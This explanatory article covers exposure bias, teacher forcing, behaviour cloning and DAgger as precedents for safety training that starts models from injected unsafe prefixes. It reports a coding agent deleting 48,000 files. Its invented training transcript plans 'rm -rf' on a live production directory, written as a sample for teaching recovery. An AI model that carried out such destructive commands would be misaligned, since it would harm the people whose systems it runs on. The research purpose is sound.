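# Exposure bias, teacher forcing and DAgger as precedents for training on forced trajectories

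## What does it mean to train a model on states it did not reach by itself?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In ordinary use, the model wrote many of those earlier tokens. Training often uses a forced trajectory, which means the trainer supplies the opening of a sentence or working session that the model did not write, and the model learns what should come next.

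The supplied opening is usually correct, as when a translation model trains on the words of human translators. It can also be deliberately wrong. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a model the beginning of an unsafe line of reasoning written by a different model, and reward the model being trained if its final answer is still safe.

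Safety researchers took up this second use only recently, but it raises an old problem. A model trained on situations that someone else created must later handle situations that result from its own actions, and these may look different. Researchers have discussed this problem for decades in sequence modelling, which covers tasks such as translation and image captioning, and in imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert.

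### Policies, states and trajectories

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in a given state, where the state is everything the policy conditions on when it acts. Here the policy is usually a language model, and an action is a token or, for a model that uses tools, a whole command. A trajectory is a run from start to finish.

For a model that only writes text, the state is the text so far. An agent, meaning a model that issues commands to a computer and reads the results, fits the same definition. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the state at turn $t$ as

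$$s_t = (x, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the task, $a_{1:t-1}$ are the agent's past actions, including any reasoning that went with them, and $o_{1:t-1}$ are the results that the computer returned. In plain words, the state is the transcript. A simple agent of this kind keeps no other record of what it did. If a trainer rewrites line 12 of the transcript, the next action depends on the new line 12, and the old one has no influence at all. That is why forcing a language model into a state is so easy. The trainer only has to write text.

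A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs over many runs of that policy. It depends on the policy because each action becomes part of the next state. For example, an agent that always lists a directory before deleting anything will seldom reach a state where it is about to delete files it hasn't looked at, while a hastier agent will reach such states often.

Data are on-policy if the current version of the model in training produced them, and off-policy otherwise. A model's own transcripts from last week are therefore off-policy if training has changed the model since. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) faces this problem because it collects a model's own unsafe reasoning and trains the model to recover from it, so it keeps the collection to a fixed size and discards the oldest pieces first.

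### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) uses the sentence "I took a long walk" as an example. Suppose a model is learning to produce it. Given "I", the model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and it might favour "went". The correct word is "took", so the update makes "took" more probable after "I". The trainer then discards "went" and gives the model "I took" as its next input. This repeats at every later position, so when the model has to predict "walk", its input is "I took a long", even if it favoured the wrong word at every earlier step.

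This is called teacher forcing. The name comes from Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989), which studies networks that feed their own output back in as input. The paper replaces the network's actual output with a "teacher signal" in later computation "whenever such a value exists" (quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*). The model learns faster this way because, without the replacement, one wrong word early in a sentence throws it off track and it is then penalized for every word after that.

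Teutsch and Mäder (2022), in *Flipped Classroom*, call the alternative free running, and write one step of each as follows:

$$\text{teacher forcing: } \hat{y}^t = f(y^{t-1}, \theta, c^{t-1}) \qquad \text{free running: } \hat{y}^t = f(\hat{y}^{t-1}, \theta, c^{t-1})$$

Here $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction, $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters and $c$ for the network's internal summary of what came before. The expressions differ only in whether the previous value is the true one or the model's prediction.

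Someone who trains a language model in the standard way does not have to choose teacher forcing separately. Standard training adjusts the model until the training text is as probable as possible, and the probability of a text breaks up, by the chain rule, into one term per word:

$$\log p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

Every term on the right-hand side conditions on the true earlier words. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that conditioning on the correct context follows from this objective.

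During generation there is no true sentence to supply, so the model continues from its own words. It writes "I", takes "I" as input, writes perhaps "went", and must then continue from "I went". The model never had to do this when it trained on the original sentence. Other sentences in a large collection surely begin with "I went", but the longer the generated text grows, the less likely it is that any training text began the same way.

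Ranzato and colleagues called this discrepancy exposure bias. In training, the model is given only histories from the data, never histories it generated itself. The term now covers both this mismatch and the harm that may follow from it. The mismatch is certain because it follows from the training procedure, but whether it does harm depends on how well the model continues from its own output. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described how the harm could arise. A wrong token early on can put the model in a part of the state space that it never visited in training, where it has not learned how to continue and one error leads to more. Exposure bias comes from how the model is trained rather than from its design, as *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) notes, so a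 different training method might remove it.

Behaviour cloning is the counterpart for actions. The policy learns to copy what an expert did in the states the expert visited. Fine-tuning a small coding agent on a stronger agent's transcripts is behaviour cloning, and it has the same mismatch because the small agent will later work from transcripts that contain its own mistakes.

### A coding agent and a full disk

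Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to free disk space on a server. OpenAI warns in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that simple instructions like "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it without asking. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

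A trainer who wants the agent to learn to stop in time after a bad start can write that start in advance. The invented transcript below shows the form such a training episode would take.

| Line | What the transcript contains | Where it comes from | Counts in the training update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task: free at least 100 GB on this server | Trainer | No |
| 2 | Command: `df -h` (how full is the disk?) | Injected prefix | No |
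| 3 | Result: 98% full | Injected prefix | No |
| 4 | Command: `du -sh /srv/*` (how large is each directory?) | Injected prefix | No |
| 5 | Result: `shop-prod` 310 GB, `old-builds` 140 GB | Injected prefix | No |
| 6 | Reasoning: `shop-prod` is the largest, so the next step is `rm -rf /srv/shop-prod` | Injected prefix | No |
| | **The injected prefix ends here** | | |
| 7 | Whatever the agent writes next | Current policy | Yes |

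The directory `shop-prod` holds the company's live web shop. On line 7 the agent can issue the deletion command, as line 6 suggests, or it can notice that the directory is live, look in `old-builds` instead, and ask the engineer before removing anything. The second option is safety recovery, a return to safe behaviour after the transcript has begun to go wrong.

Lines 2 to 6 are an injected prefix, a partial transcript that the current policy did not write but must continue as if it had. A forced start is any training episode that begins in a state the trainer chose rather than one the policy reached.

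Lines 2 to 5 of the prefix are actions and their results, and line 6 is reasoning. Experiments such as those of Peng and colleagues insert only reasoning, into models that answer questions, so no environment outside the text has to match it. To insert actions, the trainer also has to build a practice server on which `shop-prod` and `old-builds` exist at the sizes shown in the prefix. Otherwise, the first command on line 7 will return something that contradicts line 5.

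### Loss masking

The last column of the table concerns the loss, a number that adds up a contribution from each token. Training updates the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Ordinary supervised training on this whole transcript would count line 6 like any other line, so the model would learn to plan to delete production directories.

The problem is subtler in reinforcement learning, where the model tries something, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the agent recovers on line 7 and earns a high reward, an update without a precaution would make every token in the transcript more likely, including the bad plan on line 6. The agent would get credit for that plan because a good decision came after it.

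Loss masking is the precaution. The trainer gives each token $y_t$ a weight $m_t$, which is 0 inside the prefix and 1 after it. In its simplest form the update then follows

$$\sum_t m_t \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $A$, the advantage, measures how much better or worse the run scored than comparable runs, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the token becomes more likely. The masked tokens drop out of the sum. They do not drop out of the condition $y_{<t}$, so the model still reads line 6 when it writes line 7. Peng and colleagues do the same by starting their sum at the first token after the prefix, and they base the reward on the prompt and the final response alone.

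Trainers also mask some prefixes that would be good to imitate. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) start a model partway through correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. They mask the prefix because the current policy gives its tokens very low probability, and training directly on such improbable tokens makes reinforcement learning unstable.

### Why trainers force dangerous states

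A trainer could instead wait for the agent to get into trouble by itself, but this takes a long time if the agent is reasonably good. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied an agent that controlled a simulated humanoid body and had to stand without falling. After 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, another 300,000 episodes would include about three falls.

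Common forms of reinforcement learning for language models make such rarity worse. They sample a group of runs from the same starting point and compare them with each other. The advantage of run $i$, in the version that both Peng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of that run. If all runs in the group earn the same reward, there is no difference to learn from, and both teams leave such groups out of the update. Setlur and colleagues met this on problems so hard that every attempt failed. A mostly safe agent has the opposite trouble, with the same result: every attempt succeeds, and nothing in the group shows how to recover. If an agent reaches a dangerous state once in 110,000 runs and the trainer samples 16 runs at a time, only about one group in 6,900 will contain such a state at all.

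An agent can also unlearn how to avoid catastrophes because it has succeeded in avoiding them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes this in game-playing agents that learn from a store of recent experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, they disappear from the store, and the updates then no longer discourage the agent from returning to them.

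With a forced start, all 16 runs begin on line 7 of the transcript. If the agent recovers from there 30% of the time, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one recovery and at least one failure, is $1 - 0.3^{16} - 0.7^{16}$, or about 99.7%. But if it recovers only once in a thousand attempts, the chance falls below 2%. This is one reason to choose carefully where a prefix ends. Zhang and colleagues cut theirs at the first token that a monitoring model flags as unsafe, before the policy is fully committed, and found that this made recovery easier to learn. Setlur and colleagues choose prefix lengths at which the untrained model already succeeds reasonably often.

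To get this signal, the trainer must decide which failures to train the model on. Coverage is the share of the states a deployed policy will meet that are represented in training. Zhang and colleagues object to fixed prefixes from outside the model because they cover a narrow range of possible failures and differ from the errors the model makes when it runs freely. An agent that has practised recovering from `rm -rf` may still be unable to recover after overwriting a database with an empty backup.

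### Who produces the state, and what supplies the lesson

Li and colleagues sort training methods by the source of the context and the source of the label. The table compares the older methods with the new safety training on the same two criteria. Scheduled sampling mixes the model's own tokens into teacher forcing. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) has an expert correct the learner in the states that the learner reached.

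| Method | Who produces the state | What supplies the lesson there |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | The writer of the original text | The next token of the original text |
| Behaviour cloning | The expert | The expert's own action |
| Scheduled sampling | The original text or the model, by a coin flip at each token | The next token of the original text |
| DAgger | The learner, at first often in alternation with the expert | The expert's label |
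| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The current policy | A reward |
| Reinforcement learning from injected prefixes | The author of the prefix, then the current policy | A reward for what follows the prefix |

The last row is a hybrid. Its starting state comes from outside, as in teacher forcing, but its training signal is a reward, so nobody has to write the correct continuation. The forcing also stops sooner. Teacher forcing corrects the history at every token, whereas the disk-cleaning agent gets no corrections from line 7 onwards and has to continue from any new mistake it makes.

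## Why do small errors compound, and how does DAgger answer them?

A car that learns to drive by copying a human can learn something harmful even from faultless driving. People who are braking usually keep braking for a while, so in recordings of their driving the previous action almost always predicts the current one. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens if the car's policy relies on this pattern. Once the car brakes by mistake, that braking is part of its input at the next step, so it keeps braking. The recordings contain no example of how to recover, because the human driver never braked without a reason.

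Dean Pomerleau ran into the same problem in 1989 with a neural network that steered a real vehicle from camera images. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much harm it can do.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and each step has a loss between 0 (best) and 1 (worst). An expert with policy $\pi^*$ always takes the same action in the same state. A policy $\pi$ learns from the expert by behaviour cloning. On the states the expert visits, $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert with average probability $\varepsilon$, which is the error rate a trainer would measure on held-out demonstrations.

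If each mistake cost one step and had no further effect, the extra cost over the whole task would be about $T\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell proved a much weaker guarantee. With $J$ for the expected total cost of a run, it is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

To prove the bound, suppose that the expert and the cloned policy start the same task and face the same chance events. As long as the cloned policy has chosen what the expert would choose, both are in the same state, so the error rate measured on the expert's states applies. The chance that the cloned policy ever leaves the expert's path is therefore at most the sum of its error rates over the $T$ steps, which is $T\varepsilon$. A run that stays on the path does as well as the expert's, and a run that leaves it can do worse by at most 1 per step, or $T$ in all. On average, then, the cloned policy does worse than the expert by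 at most $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$.

In a 100-step task with an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of leaving the path is at most 10% and the damage at most 100, so the expected damage can reach 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes stayed isolated.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a slightly finer version of the argument. If the error rate is the same at every step, the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and $T-t+1$ steps are then lost, including step $t$. Summing over $t$ gives an extra cost of about 4.9 in the same example, roughly half the bound, because a first mistake comes on average about halfway through. The cost still grows quadratically. Both versions assume the worst at every step after the first mistake, because $\varepsilon$ describes the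 policy only on the expert's states and the policy has left those states.

No better guarantee is possible from $\varepsilon$ alone. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from the earlier paper in which the cloned policy's cost is exactly $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$. A policy can reach this cost by making all its mistakes at the first step. Since $\varepsilon$ is an average over $T$ steps, a policy for a 100-step task can be wrong 10% of the time at the first step, make no mistakes at the other 99, and still have an average error rate of 0.1%. If a mistake at the first step makes all 100 steps count as failures, the extra cost is 10% of 100, or 10.

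Rajaraman and colleagues object that this example is easy in practice, since behaviour cloning solves it after seeing the expert perform the task once. The objection is fair, because the example shows that a low error rate on the expert's states can cause quadratic damage, but not how often learners make errors in such bad places. But more data cannot remove misspecification error, which *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) separates from errors due to too few demonstrations. Misspecification error arises when the learner's model is too simple to represent the expert's policy.

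Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests also reading $T$ as an effective horizon, such as how long one mistake can still have consequences, rather than as the literal number of decisions. If a car always returns to the middle of its lane within 20 steps, an hour of driving is closer to many short tasks than to one long task.

### Kääriäinen's binary sequence

In 2006 Matti Kääriäinen found an example of the same growth in sequence prediction, where the training method is teacher forcing. The example concerns sequences of labels that are either 0 or 1 and in which each label depends on the one before. If a model trained on the true previous labels has an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the expected number of wrong labels when it runs on its own output is

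$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

The formula is easiest to follow on a sequence of $T$ binary labels in which each label equals the previous one. The model reads the previous label and should copy it, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it writes the opposite. Under teacher forcing, the trainer restores the true label after each error, so each error makes only one label wrong and the expected number of wrong labels is $T\varepsilon$. With 100 labels and an error rate of 1%, the model gets one label wrong on average.

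When the model runs on its own output, a slip at label 10 makes label 10 wrong, and the model then copies the wrong value to label 11, label 12 and so on. Only another slip can flip it back. Label $t$ is therefore wrong exactly when the number of slips so far is odd, and the probability of an odd number is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\right).$$

At a slip rate of 1%, the chance that a label is wrong is 1% for the first label, 9% for the tenth and 43% for the hundredth. Adding these chances over all $T$ labels gives Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of wrong labels. For $T = 100$, $(0.98)^{101}$ is about 0.13, so the expected number is $50 - 0.87/0.04 + 0.5$, or about 29.

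| Length of sequence | Wrong labels under teacher forcing | Wrong labels on the model's own output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 |

When the sequence grows from 10 to 20 labels, the number of mistakes nearly quadruples, close to what quadratic growth would give. Over long sequences, the number approaches $T/2$, the same as guessing by coin toss. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) conclude from this result in *Search-based Structured Prediction* that models trained on correct earlier labels can perform almost arbitrarily badly.

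The model's slip rate stays at 1% throughout. It copies a wrong label as reliably as a right one, and its situation is never unfamiliar. In the driving case, by contrast, a mistake takes the car into states where its policy is less accurate. Errors accumulate in the binary sequence because the model continues accurately from a wrong label. An agent fails in the same way when it reads a plan to delete the wrong directory and carries it out without a typing error.

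### The algorithm

In both cases, the training data lack the expert's answers in the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. Ross and Bagnell's *forward training* supplies those answers by training a separate policy for each step on the states that the earlier policies lead to, so a task of a thousand steps needs a thousand policies. Daumé and colleagues' SEARN starts from a rule that reads off the correct answers and gradually replaces it with classifiers trained on how much each possible next choice would add to the final loss. SMILe, also by Ross and Bagnell, moves from the expert to the learner gradually too, and ends with a random mixture of all the policies trained along the way, including the poor early ones.

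DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, produces a single policy with no random mixing. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, form the mixed policy $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$.
3. Run $\pi_i$ on the task for one or more trajectories of $T$ steps.
4. Ask the expert what it would do in each state that $\pi_i$ visited, and store the states with these answers as $\mathcal{D}_i$.
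5. Add $\mathcal{D}_i$ to $\mathcal{D}$.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on everything in $\mathcal{D}$.
7. Repeat from line 2 until $N$ rounds are over, then return whichever policy does best in validation.

At each step, the mixture in line 2 lets the expert act with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner act otherwise. Trainers usually set $\beta_1 = 1$, so the expert takes every action in the first round and line 6 is ordinary behaviour cloning. After that, they can set $\beta$ to 0 at once or lower it gradually, for instance to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The theory only requires that the average of the $\beta_i$ goes to 0 as the number of rounds grows. Some help from the expert can be useful early on, because a policy with little training makes many mistakes and may spend its time in states that a better policy would never reach.

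In line 4, the expert labels every state with an action, whether the expert or the learner was acting there. If the learner was acting, the expert's label goes into the dataset but does not affect the run. In Bagnell's driving example, the car follows the learned policy towards the edge of the road while the teacher keeps indicating the correct steering angle. The next state, closer to the edge, gets a label as well. This labelling is hard for a human teacher because the car does not respond to their steering, so Spencer and colleagues consider it impractical in many settings.

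Line 5 keeps the old data so that a policy that has just learned to steer away from the edge of the road does not forget how to drive in the middle. Keeping the data also stops the policy from swinging back and forth between rounds. Ross and colleagues ran SEARN with a setting that completely replaces the old policy each time, and it was unstable on one of their games.

### Why one of the policies must do well

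DAgger's training problem has an awkward circularity. The policy should do well on the states it reaches, but these states change whenever the policy changes. Ross and colleagues handle this by treating training as a game over $N$ rounds. In each round the learner commits to a policy, and only afterwards does it find out on which states it will be graded, namely the ones that this policy reached. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average error of any policy $\pi$ on the states from round $i$. The learner's average regret is

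$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \; - \; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi).$$

This is the learner's average error minus the average error of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight and used in every round. A *no-regret* method brings this difference to 0 as the number of rounds grows. Training on all the data so far, as in line 6, is no-regret under certain conditions. In online learning, it is called Follow-the-Leader because each round it picks the policy that would have done best in the previous rounds.

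The quantity $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the error of the $i$th policy on the states it reached itself (once the expert has stopped acting), which is the error that matters in deployment. If the best single policy has an average error of $\varepsilon_N$ on all the collected states, the learner's policies, each measured on its own states, have an average error of $\varepsilon_N$ plus a small regret. At least one of them must be as good as that average, and for that policy, good results in training carry over to running alone. Ross and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $T$. Line 7 chooses a policy by validation because the last one may not be as good as the average, though Bagnell adds that taking the last is usually good enough.

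All of this is useful only if $\varepsilon_N$ is small, and it may not be. Suppose the model in the copying example sees only the previous label. A 0 that resulted from a slip looks the same as a correct 0, yet the expert would answer 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. No policy can get both right, however much correction it receives, unless the model has another input that reveals the slip. Bagnell describes a real case of this kind, in which a small aircraft learned with DAgger to fly between trees almost as well as a human pilot. Many of its remaining crashes happened because it dodged a tree, the tree left its narrow field of view, and it then flew sideways into the same tree while avoiding another. It had no memory, so the state it acted on no longer included the first tree.

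The proof also needs a loss that is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped in the policy's adjustable parameters, with a single lowest point. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) shows that this condition matters. If the loss only counts whether each action is right or wrong, then on some problems no method that picks one policy per round from the original set can make its average regret vanish. Li and Zhang get around this by allowing mixtures of policies. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the DAgger theorem does not cover them. Bagnell reports that DAgger works well in practice even when the conditions do not hold.

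### The recoverability constant

A policy that rarely errs on its own states may still do great damage when it does. To convert errors into costs, Ross and colleagues introduce a constant $u$, defined by the condition that for every action $a$ in every state $s$ that the learner can reach,

$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u.$$

Here $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is the expected cost from state $s$ to the end of the task if action $a$ comes first and the expert does everything afterwards. The recoverability constant $u$ is thus the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. For a policy with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on its own states, they prove that

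$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The argument replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Suppose the learner acts for the first $k$ steps of a run and the expert acts for the rest. Raising $k$ by one changes who acts at a single step, in a state that the learner reached. The learner and the expert disagree there with an average probability of $\varepsilon$, and a disagreement adds at most $u$ to the cost, since the expert acts from then on. Going from all expert ($k=0$) to all learner ($k=T$) takes $T$ such changes, which together add at most $uT\varepsilon$. Combined with the no-regret result, this bound guarantees that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, one of DAgger's policies has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$, plus a constant that does not grow with $T$.

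The guaranteed limit on extra cost depends heavily on $u$, as the example of the agent with the full disk shows. Suppose its task takes 100 steps, a step has a cost of 1 if the agent wastes it or if the web shop is offline, and the agent errs in 1% of the states it reaches. If the worst it can do is measure the size of an irrelevant directory, an expert who takes over can run the right command next. The error wastes one step, so $u$ is 1 and the limit is 1. If the agent can also stop the shop's database by accident, and the expert needs five steps to notice and restart it, $u$ and the limit are both 5.

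Now suppose the agent can delete `shop-prod` and there is no backup. Even the expert cannot undo the deletion, so every remaining step costs 1. If this can happen near the start, $u$ is close to 100, and $uT\varepsilon$ is about 100, the same as $T^2\varepsilon$. Ross and colleagues point out that $u$ can be of the order of $T$ in the worst case, and the guarantee is then no better than that of behaviour cloning.

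In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) interpret the constant as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake, and compare two small problems. In LOOP, the learner can enter a state that the demonstrations never show. The expert could return from there, but a cloned policy has not learned how and may keep making errors until the end. Training on the expert's action in that one state would solve the problem. In CLIFF, a single mistake leads to a state that is impossible to leave. The expert's advice is useless there, so corrections help only if they make the learner more accurate before it makes the mistake.

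Swamy and colleagues define recoverability for the environment and the expert together. Adding a backup of `shop-prod` lowers $u$, but only if the expert knows how to restore it. Because $u$ is a maximum, one irreversible command that the agent could run is enough to make it large, even if nearly all the agent's actual mistakes are harmless. The bound is then too pessimistic, since the step-by-step argument adds up the damage from the agent's actual mistakes, weighted by how often it makes them.

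A trainer can also make $u$ look small by choosing a cost that doesn't measure the damage. If the cost of a step is only whether the learner disagrees with the expert, $u$ can never exceed 1. But an agent that has deleted the shop can agree with the expert at every later step, when the only thing left to do is report the deletion. The total cost is then a single disagreement, even though the company has lost its shop.

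Later theory, including *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) and work by Rajaraman and colleagues, disputes how often the learner needs to interact with the expert.

### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the policy steered a kart at fixed speed around a floating track, where it could fall off at any point. After a fall, the game put the kart back in the middle of the track. A human player supplied the correct steering. The policy was a linear formula that calculated a steering angle five times a second from the colours in a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each method got one more lap of training data, about 1,000 images, in each of 20 rounds. With DAgger, the human player drove only in the first round.

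The cloned policy did not improve as the expert drove more laps. Bagnell says it fell three or four times per lap no matter how much data it had. It kept falling because the expert's laps were all very similar and seldom showed how to get back from the edge. It had not merely memorized those laps, since its error on new images was close to its training error. The linear formula was also good enough for the track. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

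Since the model and the amount of data were the same, this is good evidence that the choice of states made the difference. It is also a favourable test for DAgger, because good steering can bring a kart from near the edge back to the middle within moments, so most mistakes are easy to correct in time.

The second game was Super Mario Bros., in which Mario must run through a stage within 60 seconds, jumping over gaps and obstacles and avoiding enemies. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact result of any future action. The learner's input was only what was on the screen around Mario and its own last six actions, and five times a second it chose which of four buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 data points, again for 20 rounds. Performance was measured by the average distance Mario covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200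 to 4,300 units long.

The cloned policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. More demonstrations did not help because they left out the same situation. Policies trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then labelled those states with actions that showed how to get out, and later policies learned them.

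DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that this small gain came from more varied data. When Mario is stuck, he produces a long series of nearly identical states, and an occasional expert action frees him to reach new ones. When the expert's share fell by only a tenth each round, the policy learned much more slowly, and after 20 rounds it was still worse but improving. DAgger did better than SMILe and every version of SEARN tested, but even its best policy covered only about 70% of an average stage, on a difficulty level that is fairly easy for human players.

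The handwriting test is the closest of the three to language modelling. The model read about 6,600 handwritten words, each split into images of single letters. It worked from left to right and could use its guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next one. A model that judged each image separately got 82% of the letters right. Teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous letter as input during training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger trained the model with its own earlier guesses as input and the true letter as the expert's answer, and reached 85.5%.

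Teacher forcing therefore did better than using no history, and exposing the model to its own mistakes improved results slightly further. The gains are modest, and the set-up gives errors little chance to compound. The words average about eight letters, and only 26 of the 154 inputs for each decision, those encoding the previous letter, depend on the model's own output. The other 128 are pixels, which earlier mistakes cannot change. Ross and colleagues cite this limited dependence as the reason the version of SEARN that had been unstable on Super Mario did about as well as DAgger on handwriting.

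## When do corrections on the learner's own states beat plain demonstrations?

DAgger needs the expert's help in every round, whereas behaviour cloning needs only recorded demonstrations. Ross and colleagues showed that the extra effort can be worthwhile, but they compared guarantees for particular methods. Later researchers studied what any method could achieve with the same amount of expert help, and their answers depend on their assumptions about the task, the learner and the expert.

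### A limit that questions to the expert do not remove

Rajaraman and colleagues compared two ways of learning from an expert. In one, the learner gets $n$ recorded demonstrations of $T$ steps each. In the other, it instead acts in $n$ runs itself and may ask the expert what to do in every state it visits. They assume so little about the task that knowing the right action in one state gives no clue about any other state, and the right action in the same state can change from one step to the next.

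If there are $S$ possible states and the expert is deterministic, cloning has an expected extra cost of at most about $ST^2/n$. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that even if the learner can query the expert, every method has some task on which its extra cost is at least about that large. So in the worst case, neither DAgger nor any other interactive method improves on cloning.

An invented game shows why the questions don't help. At each step the player sees an ordinary screen or, rarely, one of ten unusual screens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each screen has one right button, which for an unusual screen can differ from step to step, and pressing a wrong button loses the rest of the run. Over 10,000 practice runs, a given unusual screen comes up at step 40, for example, once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it never comes up there. A new run of 100 steps therefore has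 about a 3.6% chance of reaching an unusual screen at a step where the learner has never seen it. If the learner always guesses wrong in those cases, it loses about 1.8 steps per run on average. In a game of 200 steps it loses about 7.2, nearly four times as many.

A learner that asks the expert before every button press survives all its practice runs. But it cannot choose which screens appear, so it sees unusual ones only as often as they would appear in recorded demonstrations.

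One wrong button press in this game forfeits the rest of the run, so the recoverability constant $u$ is close to the horizon $T$. In such cases, DAgger's guarantee is no better than behavioral cloning's. The result doesn't rule out that DAgger does better where mistakes are easy to repair.

Rajaraman and colleagues also found that the learner can do better if it knows in advance where every action leads. Their method copies the expert in states that the demonstrations cover. In other states, it chooses actions that make the learner's state distribution resemble the expert's. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's then grows at most with $T^{3/2}$. A model that only writes text knows where its actions lead, since each one adds a token to the text. But the analysis treats every state as a separate entry in a table, and there are too many possible texts to put in one.

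### One policy for all steps

Foster, Block and Misra reached a much better result for cloning in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, published in 2024. They assume that the learner chooses from a fixed set of $M$ policies, that the expert's policy is in this set, and that training minimizes the log loss, which is the ordinary loss for language models. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result. For a deterministic expert, the extra cost of cloning is at most of the order of

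$$\frac{R \log M}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most that a whole run can cost. The number of steps does not appear in the formula.

The argument is simplest when all $M$ policies are deterministic. Suppose one of them would leave the expert's path somewhere in a run with probability $p$. The chance that it agrees with the expert at every step of $n$ demonstrations is $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. The chance that any policy that leaves the path with probability $p$ or more matches all the demonstrations is therefore at most $Me^{-pn}$. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $p = 0.2\%$, that is about 0.2%. Training will almost certainly produce a policy that stays on the expert's path in more than 99.8% of runs, however many steps a run has.

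This does not conflict with the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, because longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps, and the error rate per step, $\varepsilon$, falls as a result. If the policy makes one error in 0.2% of runs and none in the rest, $\varepsilon$ is $0.002/T$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ is $0.002T$, which grows linearly with $T$. The bound grows quadratically only if $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as the task gets longer.

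Nor does it contradict Rajaraman and colleagues, who let the right action change at every step. With $K$ possible actions, there are $K^S$ ways to assign one action to each state, so $\log M$ is $S \log K$. If a policy can assign different actions at each of $T$ steps, there are $K^{ST}$ ways, and $\log M$ is $T$ times as large. Putting both into the formula gives the following limits on extra cost:

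| What a run can cost | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 per step ($R = T$) | $ST \log K / n$ | $ST^2 \log K / n$ |
| Up to 1 in total ($R = 1$), for instance if only the final answer counts | $S \log K / n$ | $ST \log K / n$ |

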